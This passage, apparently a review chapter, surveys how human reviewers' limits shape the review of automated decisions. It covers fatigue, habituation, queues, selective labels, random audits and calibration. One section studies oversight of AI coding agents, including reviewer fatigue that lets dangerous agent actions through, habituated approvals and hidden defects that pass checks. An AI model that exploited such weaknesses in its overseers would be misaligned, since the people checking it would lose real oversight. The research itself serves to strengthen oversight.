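Kaza and colleagues tested the index with volunteers who classified moving objects on a simulated radar display as hostile or not. The volunteers clicked on each object to see details such as its speed and altitude, then worked through a printed decision tree. Anyone who followed the tree perfectly would catch 87% of hostile objects and wrongly flag 4.6% of the others.

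The first experiment measured how accuracy changed with workload. Each person did 24 two-minute rounds with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects, and could rest between rounds. The researchers kept data from 18 of the 28 participants and discarded the rest for completing less than 55% of their tasks, so the curves describe the faster participants.

Accuracy fell mainly because people ran out of time. A simple model, in which a person classifies ten objects correctly by the tree and the computer labels the rest at random, came within ten percentage points of the measured rates. With 15 objects, this model gives a sensitivity of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%, which is worse than the automated system's 81% and 18%. But the researchers chose random labels for convenience. If the system had used its own classification for objects the person didn't reach, a heavy workload would have reduced accuracy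 much less.

In the second experiment, 14 of 15 new participants gave valid data. Each worked through 12 batches of 30 objects under two referral policies, in random order. One policy used the index and rarely referred more than nine objects. The other always referred seven objects at random, which was the best fixed number according to the measured curves. The penalty was 12 for a missed hostile object and 8 for a false alarm. The index policy had a lower average penalty, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than twice in a trillion such experiments.

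Random referral is a weak baseline, however, so the result shows the value of examining cases before referring them, but not of adjusting the workload to each batch. In the researchers' simulations, the index policy cost at least 15% less than random referral in every setting. A third policy, which also ranked cases by the index but always referred the same number, did almost as well as the full index policy. An organisation could therefore get most of the benefit by finding one good workload and keeping to it, which would also make staffing easier. The full index policy would have a larger advantage if batches differed more from one another.

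### Fatigue that builds up over a session

The radar volunteers rested between rounds, so one round had little effect on the next. But the scans a radiologist has already read may affect how accurately she reads later ones. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called FALCON that decides whether to send each image to a person based on the image and how many images that person has already reviewed.

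They model her accuracy with a curve that rises during a short warm-up and then declines. After the peak, her accuracy following n reviews is

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − m))),

where m is the number of reviews at which half of the decline has happened, and k sets how steep it is. She doesn't recover during a session but starts the next one fresh. In one test, with 200 everyday images per session, simulated reviewers began at 70% to 90% accuracy and declined towards 40% to 50%. The AI was right on 65% of these images, so it was worse than a fresh reviewer and better than an exhausted one.

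FALCON learns by trial and error over many simulated sessions, with a reward for each correct final decision. Two Lagrange multipliers keep the number of reviews within a chosen range. One penalises reviews when there are too many, and the other encourages them when there are too few. Because the reward covers the whole session, the method can learn to save a reviewer's attention for later images.

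FALCON's accuracy, averaged over every possible split of work between the AI and the person, was 0.9 to 3.0 percentage points higher than the best rival's on four sets of images. The next table shows results on the everyday images for three kinds of reviewer, with each method trained on the same kind of reviewer it was tested with.

| Simulated reviewer | FALCON | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Stays accurate | 79.6% | 78.8% |
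| Tires normally | 76.9% | 73.1% |
| Tires quickly | 72.4% | 67.4% |

FALCON's lead grows with fatigue, as would be expected if the method works for the reason its designers give. But the rival methods assume that people's accuracy is constant, and the test used the same family of fatigue curves that FALCON trained on. All the reviewers were simulated, even in what Zhang and colleagues call a real-world test. That test took a published curve in which radiologists' detection rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to simulated reviewers of colon-tissue images. The simulated reviewers were equally likely to be wrong on easy and difficult images, and every image tired them equally. These results support taking fatigue into account if an organisation knows roughly how its reviewers tire, but they don't show how people tire.

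### How many of an agent's actions to send to a person

If reviewers tire, having them review everything can be less safe than having them review less. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulated this for an AI coding agent that asks for approval. The test used 125 actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labeled 42 of them as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones that should be blocked. A language model gave each action a risk score, and a person reviewed those above a chosen threshold. The rest went ahead automatically.

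The simulated reviewer was perfectly reliable up to a certain number of reviews. Each further review lowered her reliability by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%.

| Reviews before she tires | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
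| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing less than the safest share of actions let more dangerous ones past the risk score, and reviewing more than that share let more past the tired reviewer. Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and presents the result as a consequence of that assumption. The figures are also hard to apply to other settings. Two thirds of the test actions were dangerous, so the safest share in ordinary use, where most actions are harmless, could be far below 64%.

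The table also suggests that endurance matters more than the exact threshold. For the reviewer who tires after ten reviews, choosing the best share to review instead of reviewing everything cuts the dangerous actions that get through from 69% to 56%. A reviewer who lasts for 50 reviews lets through only 39% even if she reviews everything. An organisation might therefore gain more from breaks or a second reviewer than from fine-tuning the threshold, though breaks delay cases.

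Turan calls for a study that measures the curve in real reviewers, and knows of none that has done so for reviewers of agents' actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers who use coding agents, still lists as a hypothesis that developers review requests less closely as the number of requests in a session grows.

### What happens to real reviewers

The best field evidence on habituation comes from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes written by AI agents. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the share of approvals rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and the share of requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Reviewers also left an average of 22% fewer comments on specific lines of code in their latest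 reviews than in their earliest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects declined over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

Yu and colleagues think habituation explains this better than a justified increase in trust, because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But better code would also get more approvals and need fewer comments. The agents' developers updated them during the study, which had no measure of code quality, so the data can't show which explanation is right. If habituation is the cause, a night's rest won't reverse it, and a calculation based only on today's workload will overestimate the accuracy of experienced reviewers. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and checking long runs of approvals.

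Some users stop reviewing actions when there are too many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that the way users reviewed actions contributed to the problem in 105 of them. In 80 of those, actions were approved automatically, a setting some users turn on because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the request was uninformative, often because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the files. Fewer and clearer requests could therefore help more than asking users to concentrate harder. The reports don't show how often automatic approval causes trouble, since people rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong.

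**Rare harms.** A reviewer's accuracy also depends on how often she finds something. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to search for targets in cluttered images resembling luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that most of this effect disappeared when people could correct hasty answers. But in 2013, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe found a similar effect among radiologists. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in a set of mammograms when they read it as part of normal screening, where cancer is rare, and 12% when half of the mammograms they read showed cancer.

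This matters most for cases like D, where harm is rare but severe. If the reviewer has the final say and misses 30% of harmful cases instead of 10%, the value of a review falls from 4.45 to −5.5. Rarity also makes the value of one review depend on which other cases she reviews, even if the number of reviews stays the same. If a larger share of her cases are suspicious, harm is more common among them, which should help her notice it but may also cause more false alarms. Her error rates on one mix of cases may therefore not hold for another.

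*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) reviews research which found that people also tend to accept automated suggestions even when the suggestions are wrong, and agree with them more often if they see them before forming an opinion. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) found a related shortcut in interviews with 17 experienced developers, some of whom treated code that passed its tests as correct.

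Suppose a reviewer confirms the default action in a share d of cases and judges the rest independently. Confirming the default avoids no loss, so the average value of her reviews is multiplied by 1 − d. If d is 40%, a review of case B is worth 4.59 instead of 7.65. Her overall accuracy may not reveal the problem. In cases like A, a reviewer who always confirms the default adds no value but is right 99% of the time, while the good reviewer from the earlier examples adds value but is right only about 95% of the time.

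In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) observed 36 people as each supervised an AI coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed a visible check in two, and passed the checks but contained a hidden defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

In the first round, participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden defects. They then saw how their solutions had performed, and in the second round they fixed 18 of 35. The improvement could come from this feedback or from practice. In 34 of the 43 tasks where participants missed a defect, they still rated their confidence that the code met all requirements at four or five out of five. An organisation therefore can't rely on reviewers to say which of their own approvals need a second look.

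Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so five more minutes of review wouldn't necessarily have caught the other defects. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible failure and the hidden defect. These numbers are small, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty.

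The participants were mostly intermediate programmers, so these rates may not apply to professionals. Fixing a defect is also harder than flagging one. On the other hand, a third of the tasks had hidden defects. If defects are much rarer in ordinary work, as they may be with a good agent, people could be even less likely to look for them.

### Several reviewers with different skills

An organisation with more than one reviewer must also decide who gets which case. Sending each case to the most accurate person available can be a mistake. Suppose the good and the poor reviewer from the earlier examples have time for one case each, and the system can ignore their verdicts. A review by the good reviewer is worth 7.65 on case B and 4.45 on case D, while one by the poor reviewer is worth 3.58 on B and nothing on D.

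If B arrives first and goes to the better reviewer, D goes to the weaker one and the total is 7.65. The better reviewer is better at both cases, but her advantage is larger on D, so swapping the cases raises the total to 8.03.

Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, assign a batch of fraud alerts to analysts with limited workloads. One model estimates the probability that each alert is fraudulent. A second estimates how likely each analyst is to judge each alert correctly, and can learn this from records in which only one analyst saw each alert. Training gives more weight to the more costly kind of error. A solver then assigns all the alerts together to maximise the estimated number of correct decisions within each analyst's limit.

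They tested the method on synthetic bank account applications modelled on real ones, with teams of nine simulated analysts. The six scenarios differed in their costs and numbers of alerts. On average, the method reduced the cost of mistakes by 8.4%. In five scenarios, it clearly beat an earlier method that sends each alert to the analyst who seems best at it until that analyst reaches capacity. The result in the sixth was inconclusive. In one typical scenario, where a missed fraud cost 1, the cost per 100 alerts was 3.40 with the new method, 3.63 with the earlier one and 4.0 with random assignment.

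In the test, each analyst and the automated classifier had to take roughly a tenth of the alerts, so it shows how to divide a fixed amount of review but not how much review is worthwhile. In practice, such a system could make good analysts look bad by giving them the hardest alerts. Alves and colleagues suggest also sending everyone some randomly chosen alerts so that managers can compare analysts fairly.

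Wu, Kher and Smyth (2026), in *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints*, remove the need for a batch and for past records. Cases arrive one at a time, and each reviewer, who may be a person or a model, should receive a fixed share of them in the long run. They prove that the best rule gives each case to the reviewer with the highest

μ(x) − λ,

where μ(x) is the reviewer's expected accuracy on a case with features x, and λ is a shadow price for that reviewer's time. This is the Lagrangian method from before, with a separate price for each reviewer. A reviewer who is good at everything has a high price, so she gets only the cases where her advantage is greatest.

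Neither quantity is known at the start. The method estimates μ from the results of earlier cases and replaces λ with a running count of how far each reviewer is above her share. Suppose a reviewer should get 20% of cases. Each case she receives adds 0.8 to her count, and each case that goes to someone else subtracts 0.2, down to a minimum of zero. In the main experiments, the method subtracts half of this count from her score. One case therefore lowers her score by 40 percentage points of accuracy, and this penalty returns to zero after four cases have gone to others.

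Wu and colleagues tested this method on medical images, bank records, exam questions and other tasks. It made fewer errors than random assignment in the same proportions at every division of work they tried. Most of the reviewers were models, but one dataset paired a human annotator with an image classifier. The method also assumes that the correct answer arrives right after each decision and that all errors are equally bad. A bank may not learn for weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, and a missed fraud costs it far more than a false alarm.

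Neither of these methods accounts for a drop in a reviewer's accuracy as she takes on more cases. They limit her workload instead, so someone has to choose a good limit. For equally skilled reviewers, an even split is often best. If two people with the accuracy curve from the first table share 16 cases like B, taking eight each avoids a loss of 112.1, while a split of ten and six avoids 107.8. When skills and accuracy curves differ, the organisation would have to search over combinations of everyone's workloads. Nine analysts with ten possible workloads each have a billion combinations, so a larger team would need an approximate method.

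## Cases that arrive over time and what their reviews teach

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on a payment at 9:00 isn't available for the one that arrives at 9:05. If cases arrive faster than she can finish them, they form a queue, and each case she receives makes others wait. Even if she is idle when a case arrives, reviewing it may delay a more valuable case that comes in before she has finished.

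### What it costs to lengthen the queue

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, calculate this cost for a language model that answers questions with help from human experts. At most one question arrives in each round. The model produces an answer with a confidence level, and the system either releases the answer or puts the case in the experts' queue, depending on that confidence level, the number of cases already waiting and the number of rounds left. The system incurs a penalty for each wrong answer it releases, each review and each round that a case waits. The calculation assumes that the experts are never wrong.

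The best rule is to send a case to the experts when its expected error cost, the expected loss from releasing the answer without review, is greater than the marginal cost of adding it to the queue. The marginal cost is the cost of the review plus the expected rise in all later costs from making the queue one case longer. This marginal cost works like the shadow price under a fixed budget, except that it changes from round to round. Saketos and colleagues prove that it never falls as the queue grows. If reviewers can be wrong, an organisation can use the value of review in place of the expected error cost.

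The last round is the easiest to work out, because no later cases will arrive and only the new case's own wait matters. Suppose a wrong answer costs 10, a review costs 0.5 and each round of waiting costs 0.1. In any round, the experts have a 0.5 chance of finishing one case, so a case takes them two rounds on average. If b cases are already waiting, the experts must finish b + 1 cases, which takes (b + 1)/0.5 rounds on average. The round in which the case arrives is free, so the marginal cost is

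0.5 + 0.1((b + 1)/0.5 − 1).

With an empty queue, the marginal cost of a review is 0.6. Dividing this by the error cost of 10 gives a threshold of 6%, so a review is worthwhile if the answer has more than a 6% chance of being wrong. With nine cases waiting, the marginal cost is 2.4 and the threshold is 24%.

In earlier rounds, the new case also delays later cases or makes them no longer worth sending. Suppose a case arrives in every round, and half of the cases have a 20% chance of being wrong while the other half have a 1% chance. Solving the model for a long series of rounds gives the thresholds in the last column.

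| Cases already waiting | Threshold in the last round | Threshold with many rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 9.6% |
| 1 | 8% | 16.8% |
| 2 | 10% | 20.4% |
| 9 | 24% | 34.4% |

In the last round, the system should send a case with a 20% chance of being wrong to the experts even if six others are waiting. With many rounds left, it should do so only if at most one other is waiting. It should also release an answer with an 8% chance of being wrong unreviewed, even if the experts are idle. Reviewing that answer would avoid an expected loss of 0.8 and add only 0.6 in expert time and waiting, but it might also delay a 20% case.

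The best rule in this example has an average loss of 0.53 per round, counting errors, reviews and waiting. Using the last-round thresholds in every round raises the loss to 0.68, and never reviewing raises it to 1.05. Sending every 20% case to the experts, however long the queue, would eventually be worst of all, because those cases arrive as fast as the experts can finish them and the queue tends to keep growing.

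### Groups that nobody checks

These calculations assume that the error rate at each confidence level is known. Usually the system has to estimate it from the reviews themselves. A review's total value is then its value as defined earlier plus the expected improvement in later decisions.

A review can be worth much more for improving later decisions than for correcting the answer reviewed. Suppose a wrong answer means a loss of 10 and a review, including the wait, means a loss of 0.6. For a new kind of question, there is a 90% chance that the model gets 1% wrong and a 10% chance that it gets 30% wrong. The average error rate is 3.9%, so reviewing one answer avoids an expected loss of 0.39, which is less than the 0.6 lost on the review. A system that counted only immediate corrections would therefore never review these answers. Reviewing 20 of them would lose about 4, but the system could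 then continue only if at least three of the 20 were wrong. Over the next 1,000 questions, that would save about 231 on average.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) describes *selective labels* as a selection bias that arises when earlier decisions hide the true outcomes of some cases. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if a judge released that person, so nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists other examples, including laboratory tests, child welfare, content moderation and wildlife conservation. In the review of automated decisions, the missing labels are those of the unreviewed cases.

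Selective labels can make a system permanently wrong about a group of cases. Suppose the model gets 20% of some kind of question wrong, but the first five answers that experts check are all right, which has about a one in three chance of happening. A system that relies on the plain average then estimates the error rate at zero and stops sending these questions to the experts. It gets no more labels for them, so the estimate stays wrong. An overestimate of the error rate corrects itself, because the experts keep reviewing those cases and find that the answers are mostly right.

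The same bias affects reports of how well a system works. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* cites research that found that testing credit algorithms on approved applicants misrepresented the algorithms' accuracy and fairness among all applicants. Similarly, if a bank reviews only suspicious payments, the fraud rate among them is far higher than the rate among all payments.

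### Acting on a cautious estimate

Saketos and colleagues' remedy is to treat each confidence level as if its accuracy were the lowest that the reviews so far make plausible. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, gives a level with no reviews an accuracy of zero, which makes the system keen to send its cases to the experts. If a level has had n reviews and a share a of the answers were right, the cautious estimate is the smallest accuracy q for which

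n[a ln(a/q) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − q))] ≤ ln T + ln ln T,

where T is the total number of rounds. The expression in square brackets is the relative entropy, which measures how badly an accuracy of q fits the observed share. More reviews make the left-hand side larger for any q below a, so the cautious estimate moves closer to the observed share.

Over 10,000 rounds, five correct answers out of five give a cautious accuracy of only 10%, so the unlucky group above would keep getting reviews. A hundred out of a hundred give 89%. With a threshold of 6%, a level whose answers are always right needs 185 reviews before the system stops sending its cases to an idle expert. The algorithm still postpones these exploratory reviews when many cases are waiting.

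Saketos and colleagues measure KL-PBD by its *regret*, the extra expected cost compared with the best rule for someone who knew every accuracy from the start. If each accuracy is clearly above or below the thresholds that matter, regret grows at most with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from 10,000 rounds to 100 million would roughly double it. In the worst case, where some accuracies are very close to a threshold, regret grows roughly with the square root, so four times as many rounds would double it. In both cases, the extra cost per case shrinks towards zero. The researchers also prove that no algorithm can improve much on these growth rates.

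They tested the algorithm on questions with known answers, which stood in for the experts. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, answered each question 20 times, and its confidence was the share of answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round of waiting. The experts could finish a case in 35% of rounds, and their queue had room for eight cases. The table gives the average regret after 100,000 questions.

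| How the system decides | School maths | Competition maths | Medical exams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious estimate (KL-PBD) | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| Less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain average of past reviews | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Confidence taken at face value | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| Similar cautious rule that ignores the queue | 224 | 7,647 | 7,611 |

The plain average does badly because of selective labels. In a test with another small model, the plain average's regret ranged from 11 to 10,658 across runs on the same questions. The runs that sent the fewest cases to experts generally had the highest regret. Luck in the first few reviews apparently determined which runs went wrong.

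Taking the model's confidence at face value works only if that confidence is informative. On the medical questions, the model was right only 79% of the time when all 20 of its answers agreed. Agreement was a better guide on competition maths, where taking confidence at face value led to less regret than the cautious estimate. But the gap narrows with more questions, because regret grows in proportion to their number under the face-value method and levels off under the cautious estimate. After 200,000 questions, regret was 465 for the face-value method and 545 for the cautious estimate.

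Ignoring the queue hurt performance because deferred cases piled up. This disadvantage disappeared when the researchers let the experts finish every case before the next one arrived. The less cautious version, which needs fewer reviews before it relies on a confidence level, did best in eight of nine tests, so the standard version seems more cautious than necessary in practice.

The guarantees and the tests both assume that accuracy at each level never changes. This matters a great deal for a rule that eventually stops reviewing the levels it classifies as safe. If a supplier updates the model and accuracy falls at one of those levels, the estimate will stay high because it is based only on old labels. An organisation would have to discard old labels after every update or keep reviewing some cases from every level.

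### Posts that do harm while they wait

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) studies a queue in which waiting is harmful for a different reason. A harmful post on a social platform does damage for as long as people can see it, and a harmless post the software removed stays down until someone restores it. Facebook reported 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers in 2023, or four million posts a month for each reviewer.

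In their model, the software sorts posts into types and keeps or removes each post based on the average harm of its type. If this default action has an expected loss of r per period and people would view the post for ℓ periods, leaving the post unreviewed has an expected loss of rℓ, and reviewing it after d periods still leaves a loss of rd.

Reviewing no posts and reviewing every post in order of arrival both fail badly. Suppose one post arrives in every period and the reviewers can finish one every two periods. With no review, every post causes its full expected loss, although the reviewers could have prevented half of the total. Reviewing posts in order of arrival does little better in the long run, because the queue grows until every review comes after people would have stopped viewing the post, when it can no longer help. A fixed threshold for review can fail too, because the flow of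 posts and the number of reviewers on duty change during the day.

Lykouris and Weng's rule sends a post to review if rℓ, multiplied by a small weight, is at least the number of posts of the same type already waiting. With four types of post that people view for 100 periods each, the weight is 0.05. The rule then sends a post with an r of 0.8 to review if four or fewer posts of its type are waiting, and a post with an r of 0.2 if at most one is. When a reviewer is free, they take the oldest post from the type with the highest product of number waiting and review speed.

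Lykouris and Weng's rule uses the queue length to estimate what the reviewers' time is worth, much as the method of Wu and colleagues uses a running count. The rule therefore needs no forecast of how many posts will arrive or how many reviewers will be on duty, and its guarantee holds when both vary. Saketos and colleagues assume that arrivals and reviewer speed follow a stable pattern, which their system can learn. This assumption lets them compare their algorithm with the best possible rule for the same queue, while Lykouris and Weng use an idealised benchmark in which waiting does no harm. Lykouris and Weng's rule would be better for a platform with sudden surges, while a hospital department with steady demand might prefer the more exact calculation of Saketos and colleagues.

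Learning is also harder on the platform, because the labels determine the default action as well as which posts get reviewed. In one of Lykouris and Weng's examples, half of the text posts and 95% of the videos are harmful, but people view videos for only about a hundredth as long. The system has no labels for videos. It sets the value of reviewing them as high as the data allow, which has the same effect as a cautious estimate of accuracy. Videos join the queue, but there are always more text posts waiting, so the reviewers almost certainly never open a video. Without labels, the system estimates the average harm of a video as zero and leaves them all up.

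If the platform knew the true figures, it would remove videos by default and be wrong only 5% of the time, so there would be little need to review them. Nearly all the value of reviewing a video here comes from learning which default is right. Lykouris and Weng add a separate priority queue for posts whose type may have the wrong default. The queue holds at most one post at a time, so these reviews never take up much of the reviewers' capacity.

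Saketos and colleagues don't need such a queue because all their cases share one queue with limited room, which means only a handful of labels can be missing due to waiting. The fixed shares in Wu and colleagues' method have a similar benefit, since every reviewer keeps receiving cases and the system keeps learning how accurate each reviewer is.

### Reviewing a small random share

A simpler safeguard is to review a random sample of all cases, including those that seem safe, to measure how often the system is wrong. Random review can also deter people from exploiting the review rule.

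Suppose a bank handles 10,000 payments a day. It considers 1,000 of them risky and reviews each of those with a probability of 50%. It reviews each of the other 9,000 with a probability of 2%. Unknown to the bank, 100 of the risky payments and 90 of the others are fraudulent.

| | Risky payments | Other payments | All payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,000 | 9,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of review | 50% | 2% | |
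| Expected reviews | 500 | 180 | 680 |
| Expected frauds found | 50 | 1.8 | 51.8 |
| Frauds found, divided by chance of review | 100 | 90 | 190 |

Among the reviewed payments, 7.6% are fraudulent, four times the true rate of 1.9%. To correct this, the bank can count each fraud it finds as 1/π frauds, where π is the probability that it would review that payment. A fraud among the risky payments counts as 2, and one among the others counts as 50. This is the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, published in 1952. It is unbiased because each fraudulent payment adds 1/π to the estimate with probability π and nothing otherwise, which averages exactly 1.

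The estimate for a single day is very rough, though. If the bank selects each payment independently, its standard deviation is about 67 frauds, compared with a true total of 190. Most of this variation comes from the low-risk payments, where finding one more fraud raises the estimate by 50. Doubling their review probability to 4% would reduce the standard deviation to about 48 but require 180 more reviews a day. Averaging over 100 days instead would reduce it to about 7 with no extra reviews, as long as the fraud rate doesn't change in the meantime.

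The method fails if any kind of case has no chance of review, because no weight can make up for labels that don't exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues warn that standard corrections for selection bias often can't solve the problem of selective labels, even when the data contain everything that influenced the earlier decisions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets exact results only by assuming that every kind of case has some chance of receiving a label, and that labelled and unlabelled cases with the same recorded features are alike. If people used unrecorded information to choose the cases, the paper can in general give only a range. Random selection with known probabilities meets both conditions by design.

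Random selection isn't always acceptable. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) deals with neurological patients, whose treatment determines whether anyone can observe if they would have recovered. Nobody could assign such treatment at random just to collect labels. The paper instead uses experts' judgments of what would have happened, treating them as informative but imperfect. Most organisations that review automated decisions are in an easier position, since having an analyst check a randomly chosen payment rarely harms anyone.

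### Tax audits that also measure the tax gap

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has long had to use the same scarce examiners to recover money and measure error rates. It audits some tax returns because they look likely to yield unpaid tax. It has also audited a random sample, about 15,000 returns a year for much of the 2010s, to estimate how much tax people fail to pay. Henderson, Chugg and colleagues worked with the agency to test whether one set of audits could do both (*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation*, 2022).

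The results of the random audits from 2006 to 2014 served as a small model of the whole population. Each year, an algorithm could choose 600 returns from more than 10,000, and it received the audit results a year later. It chose at random for the first two years. After that, a statistical model predicted how much extra tax each audit would bring in.

Their own method, *adaptive bin sampling*, sorts the returns into groups with similar predictions. It draws a group at random, favouring groups with higher predictions, and then draws a return from that group, with each return equally likely. Every return therefore has a known chance of an audit, so the researchers can weight the results as in the bank example. One setting controls how strongly the method favours returns with high predictions, and another guarantees each group a minimum chance of being drawn.

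The table shows the total revenue over the nine years and how well each approach estimated the average unpaid tax. Bias is how far the estimates were off on average over 20 repetitions, and spread is their standard deviation, both as a percentage of the true value. The last column gives the share of audits that changed the tax bill by less than $200.

| Choice of audits and source of the estimate | Revenue | Bias | Spread | Little or no change |
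|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions, estimate from the model | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the model | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Highest predictions plus a random share, estimate from the random share only | $41.3m | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bin sampling, weighted estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
| All at random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

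Random audits brought in less than a third of the revenue of any other approach, and more than half of the people audited owed almost nothing extra. The revenue differences between the other approaches were within the margin of error. An agency could therefore get a nearly unbiased estimate while losing little or no revenue, but the estimate would vary a lot.

Adding a random share and estimating from the model gave a typical error, counting both bias and spread, of about 10%, compared with about 25% for adaptive bin sampling. Henderson and colleagues still consider such estimates unacceptable for many public uses, because nothing guarantees that the bias will stay small. They could measure the bias only because they already had audit results for every return in the test, which a tax agency never has. A company that needs a rough error rate for its own planning might reasonably prefer the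 model's estimate.

Always auditing the returns with the highest predictions brought in the most money, even though the plain average did badly in Saketos and colleagues' tests. Henderson and colleagues suggest that prediction errors and yearly changes in the population produced enough accidental exploration, and warn that this may not happen with more returns and more audits. The two years of random audits at the start probably also helped. The model also learned about each return from similar ones, while Saketos and colleagues' system learned about each confidence level separately.

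The IRS has since moved in this direction, according to *Tax Gap*, a 2024 report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The IRS dropped its traditional random sampling after tax year 2019. For tax year 2021 it selected 4,000 returns, less than a third of the 2015 sample. It drew 1,500 of them from a sample in which every return had a chance of selection, with groups designed to pick up new kinds of error. The other 2,500 were returns that its models predicted would yield large changes. IRS officials told GAO that the smaller sample would make the estimate of unpaid tax more uncertain. The number of sampled returns that claimed a tax credit for low-paid workers has fallen from more than 2,500 a year to fewer than 500. When GAO reported, the IRS had no documented plan for evaluating the new method. The IRS went through major staff cuts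 in 2025 (GAO 2026), so its examiners' time is probably scarcer now.

Even a perfect random sample would measure only the errors that examiners find, and weighting by selection probability corrects only for which cases were reviewed. The IRS adjusts its estimates for errors that its examiners miss. For sole proprietors in 2014 to 2016, this raised the estimate of unpaid tax from $34 billion to $80 billion, and officials told GAO they didn't know whether the adjustment was too large or too small. In a small trial, the agency had specialists in very wealthy taxpayers look at some of the same returns as the usual examiners, and the two groups generally picked out different problems.

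## Estimating the inputs from data

Ranking cases by the value of review requires five estimates for each kind of case: the probability that it is harmful, the size of the harm, the reviewer's accuracy, the chance that someone acts on her verdict, and the time the review takes. Each estimate tends to have its own kind of error. Choosing the cases with the highest estimated values adds another, because estimates that are too high are more likely to reach the top of the list.

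### The probability of harm

A model's score may look like a probability without being one. An organisation can check the score's *calibration*, meaning how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies, by grouping past cases with similar scores and comparing each group's average score with the share of its cases that turned out to be harmful. The cases need to come from a random sample or be weighted to account for their chance of review, because selective labels would otherwise distort the frequencies.

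Checking a model's calibration takes many labels near the decision threshold, where calibration matters most. Suppose a bank's threshold is 7.4%, and 90 out of 1,000 randomly chosen payments scored near 9% turn out to be fraudulent. The 95% interval for the true rate runs from 7.2% to 10.8%, so the bank can't be sure it should block such payments. The average calibration error across all payments can be tiny even if the model is badly wrong near the threshold, for example if 95% of payments score below 1% and the model is right about those.

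Many repairs adjust the *log-odds* of a probability p, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). Temperature scaling, which *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* applied to its chest X-ray model, divides every log-odds by the same number, which the analyst chooses to fit a set of labelled cases. This makes all the probabilities more extreme or all of them less extreme, but leaves 50% at 50%. It can't repair a model whose log-odds are all too low by the same amount, the error to expect when harm becomes more common. If fraud rises from 5% to 12.5% of payments and the evidence in each payment is as informative as before, the correct log-odds of every payment rise by about 1. The log-odds from a model trained on the old payments will be too low by that amount until someone retrains the model or adds a constant to them.

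This kind of error does not change a ranking by risk, because it moves every case in the same direction, but it can change a ranking by value. The table shows the recalculated value of having the good reviewer from the earlier examples review cases A to D, whose true probabilities of harm are 1%, 9%, 50% and 0.5%.

| Model's log-odds | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.41 | 7.65 | 0 | 4.45 |
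| Too high by 1 | 1.92 | 5.37 | 0 | 0 |
| Too low by 1 | 0 | 2.68 | 4.26 | 7.64 |

When the log-odds are too low, D and C rank first and second, although a review of C is actually worth nothing. When they are too high, D drops out of the ranking because the reviewer's all-clear no longer seems reliable enough to act on.

*Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* tested how often such errors produce false positives, cases where the human's answer seems to have value but has none. It simulated 10,000 cases in each of two settings. In the mixed setting, each of two possible states had its own best action, and the human's answer changed the best action in about 35% of cases. In the safe-action setting, a version of the simulation described earlier, one cautious action remained best whatever the human said. Without any deliberate error, the method produced no false positives in either setting.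 The researchers then shifted the log-odds of one belief at a time by 1. The table shows the share of truly worthless cases that became false positives.

| Belief with the error | Direction | Mixed setting | Safe-action setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's belief before the review | Down | 50.9% | 0% |
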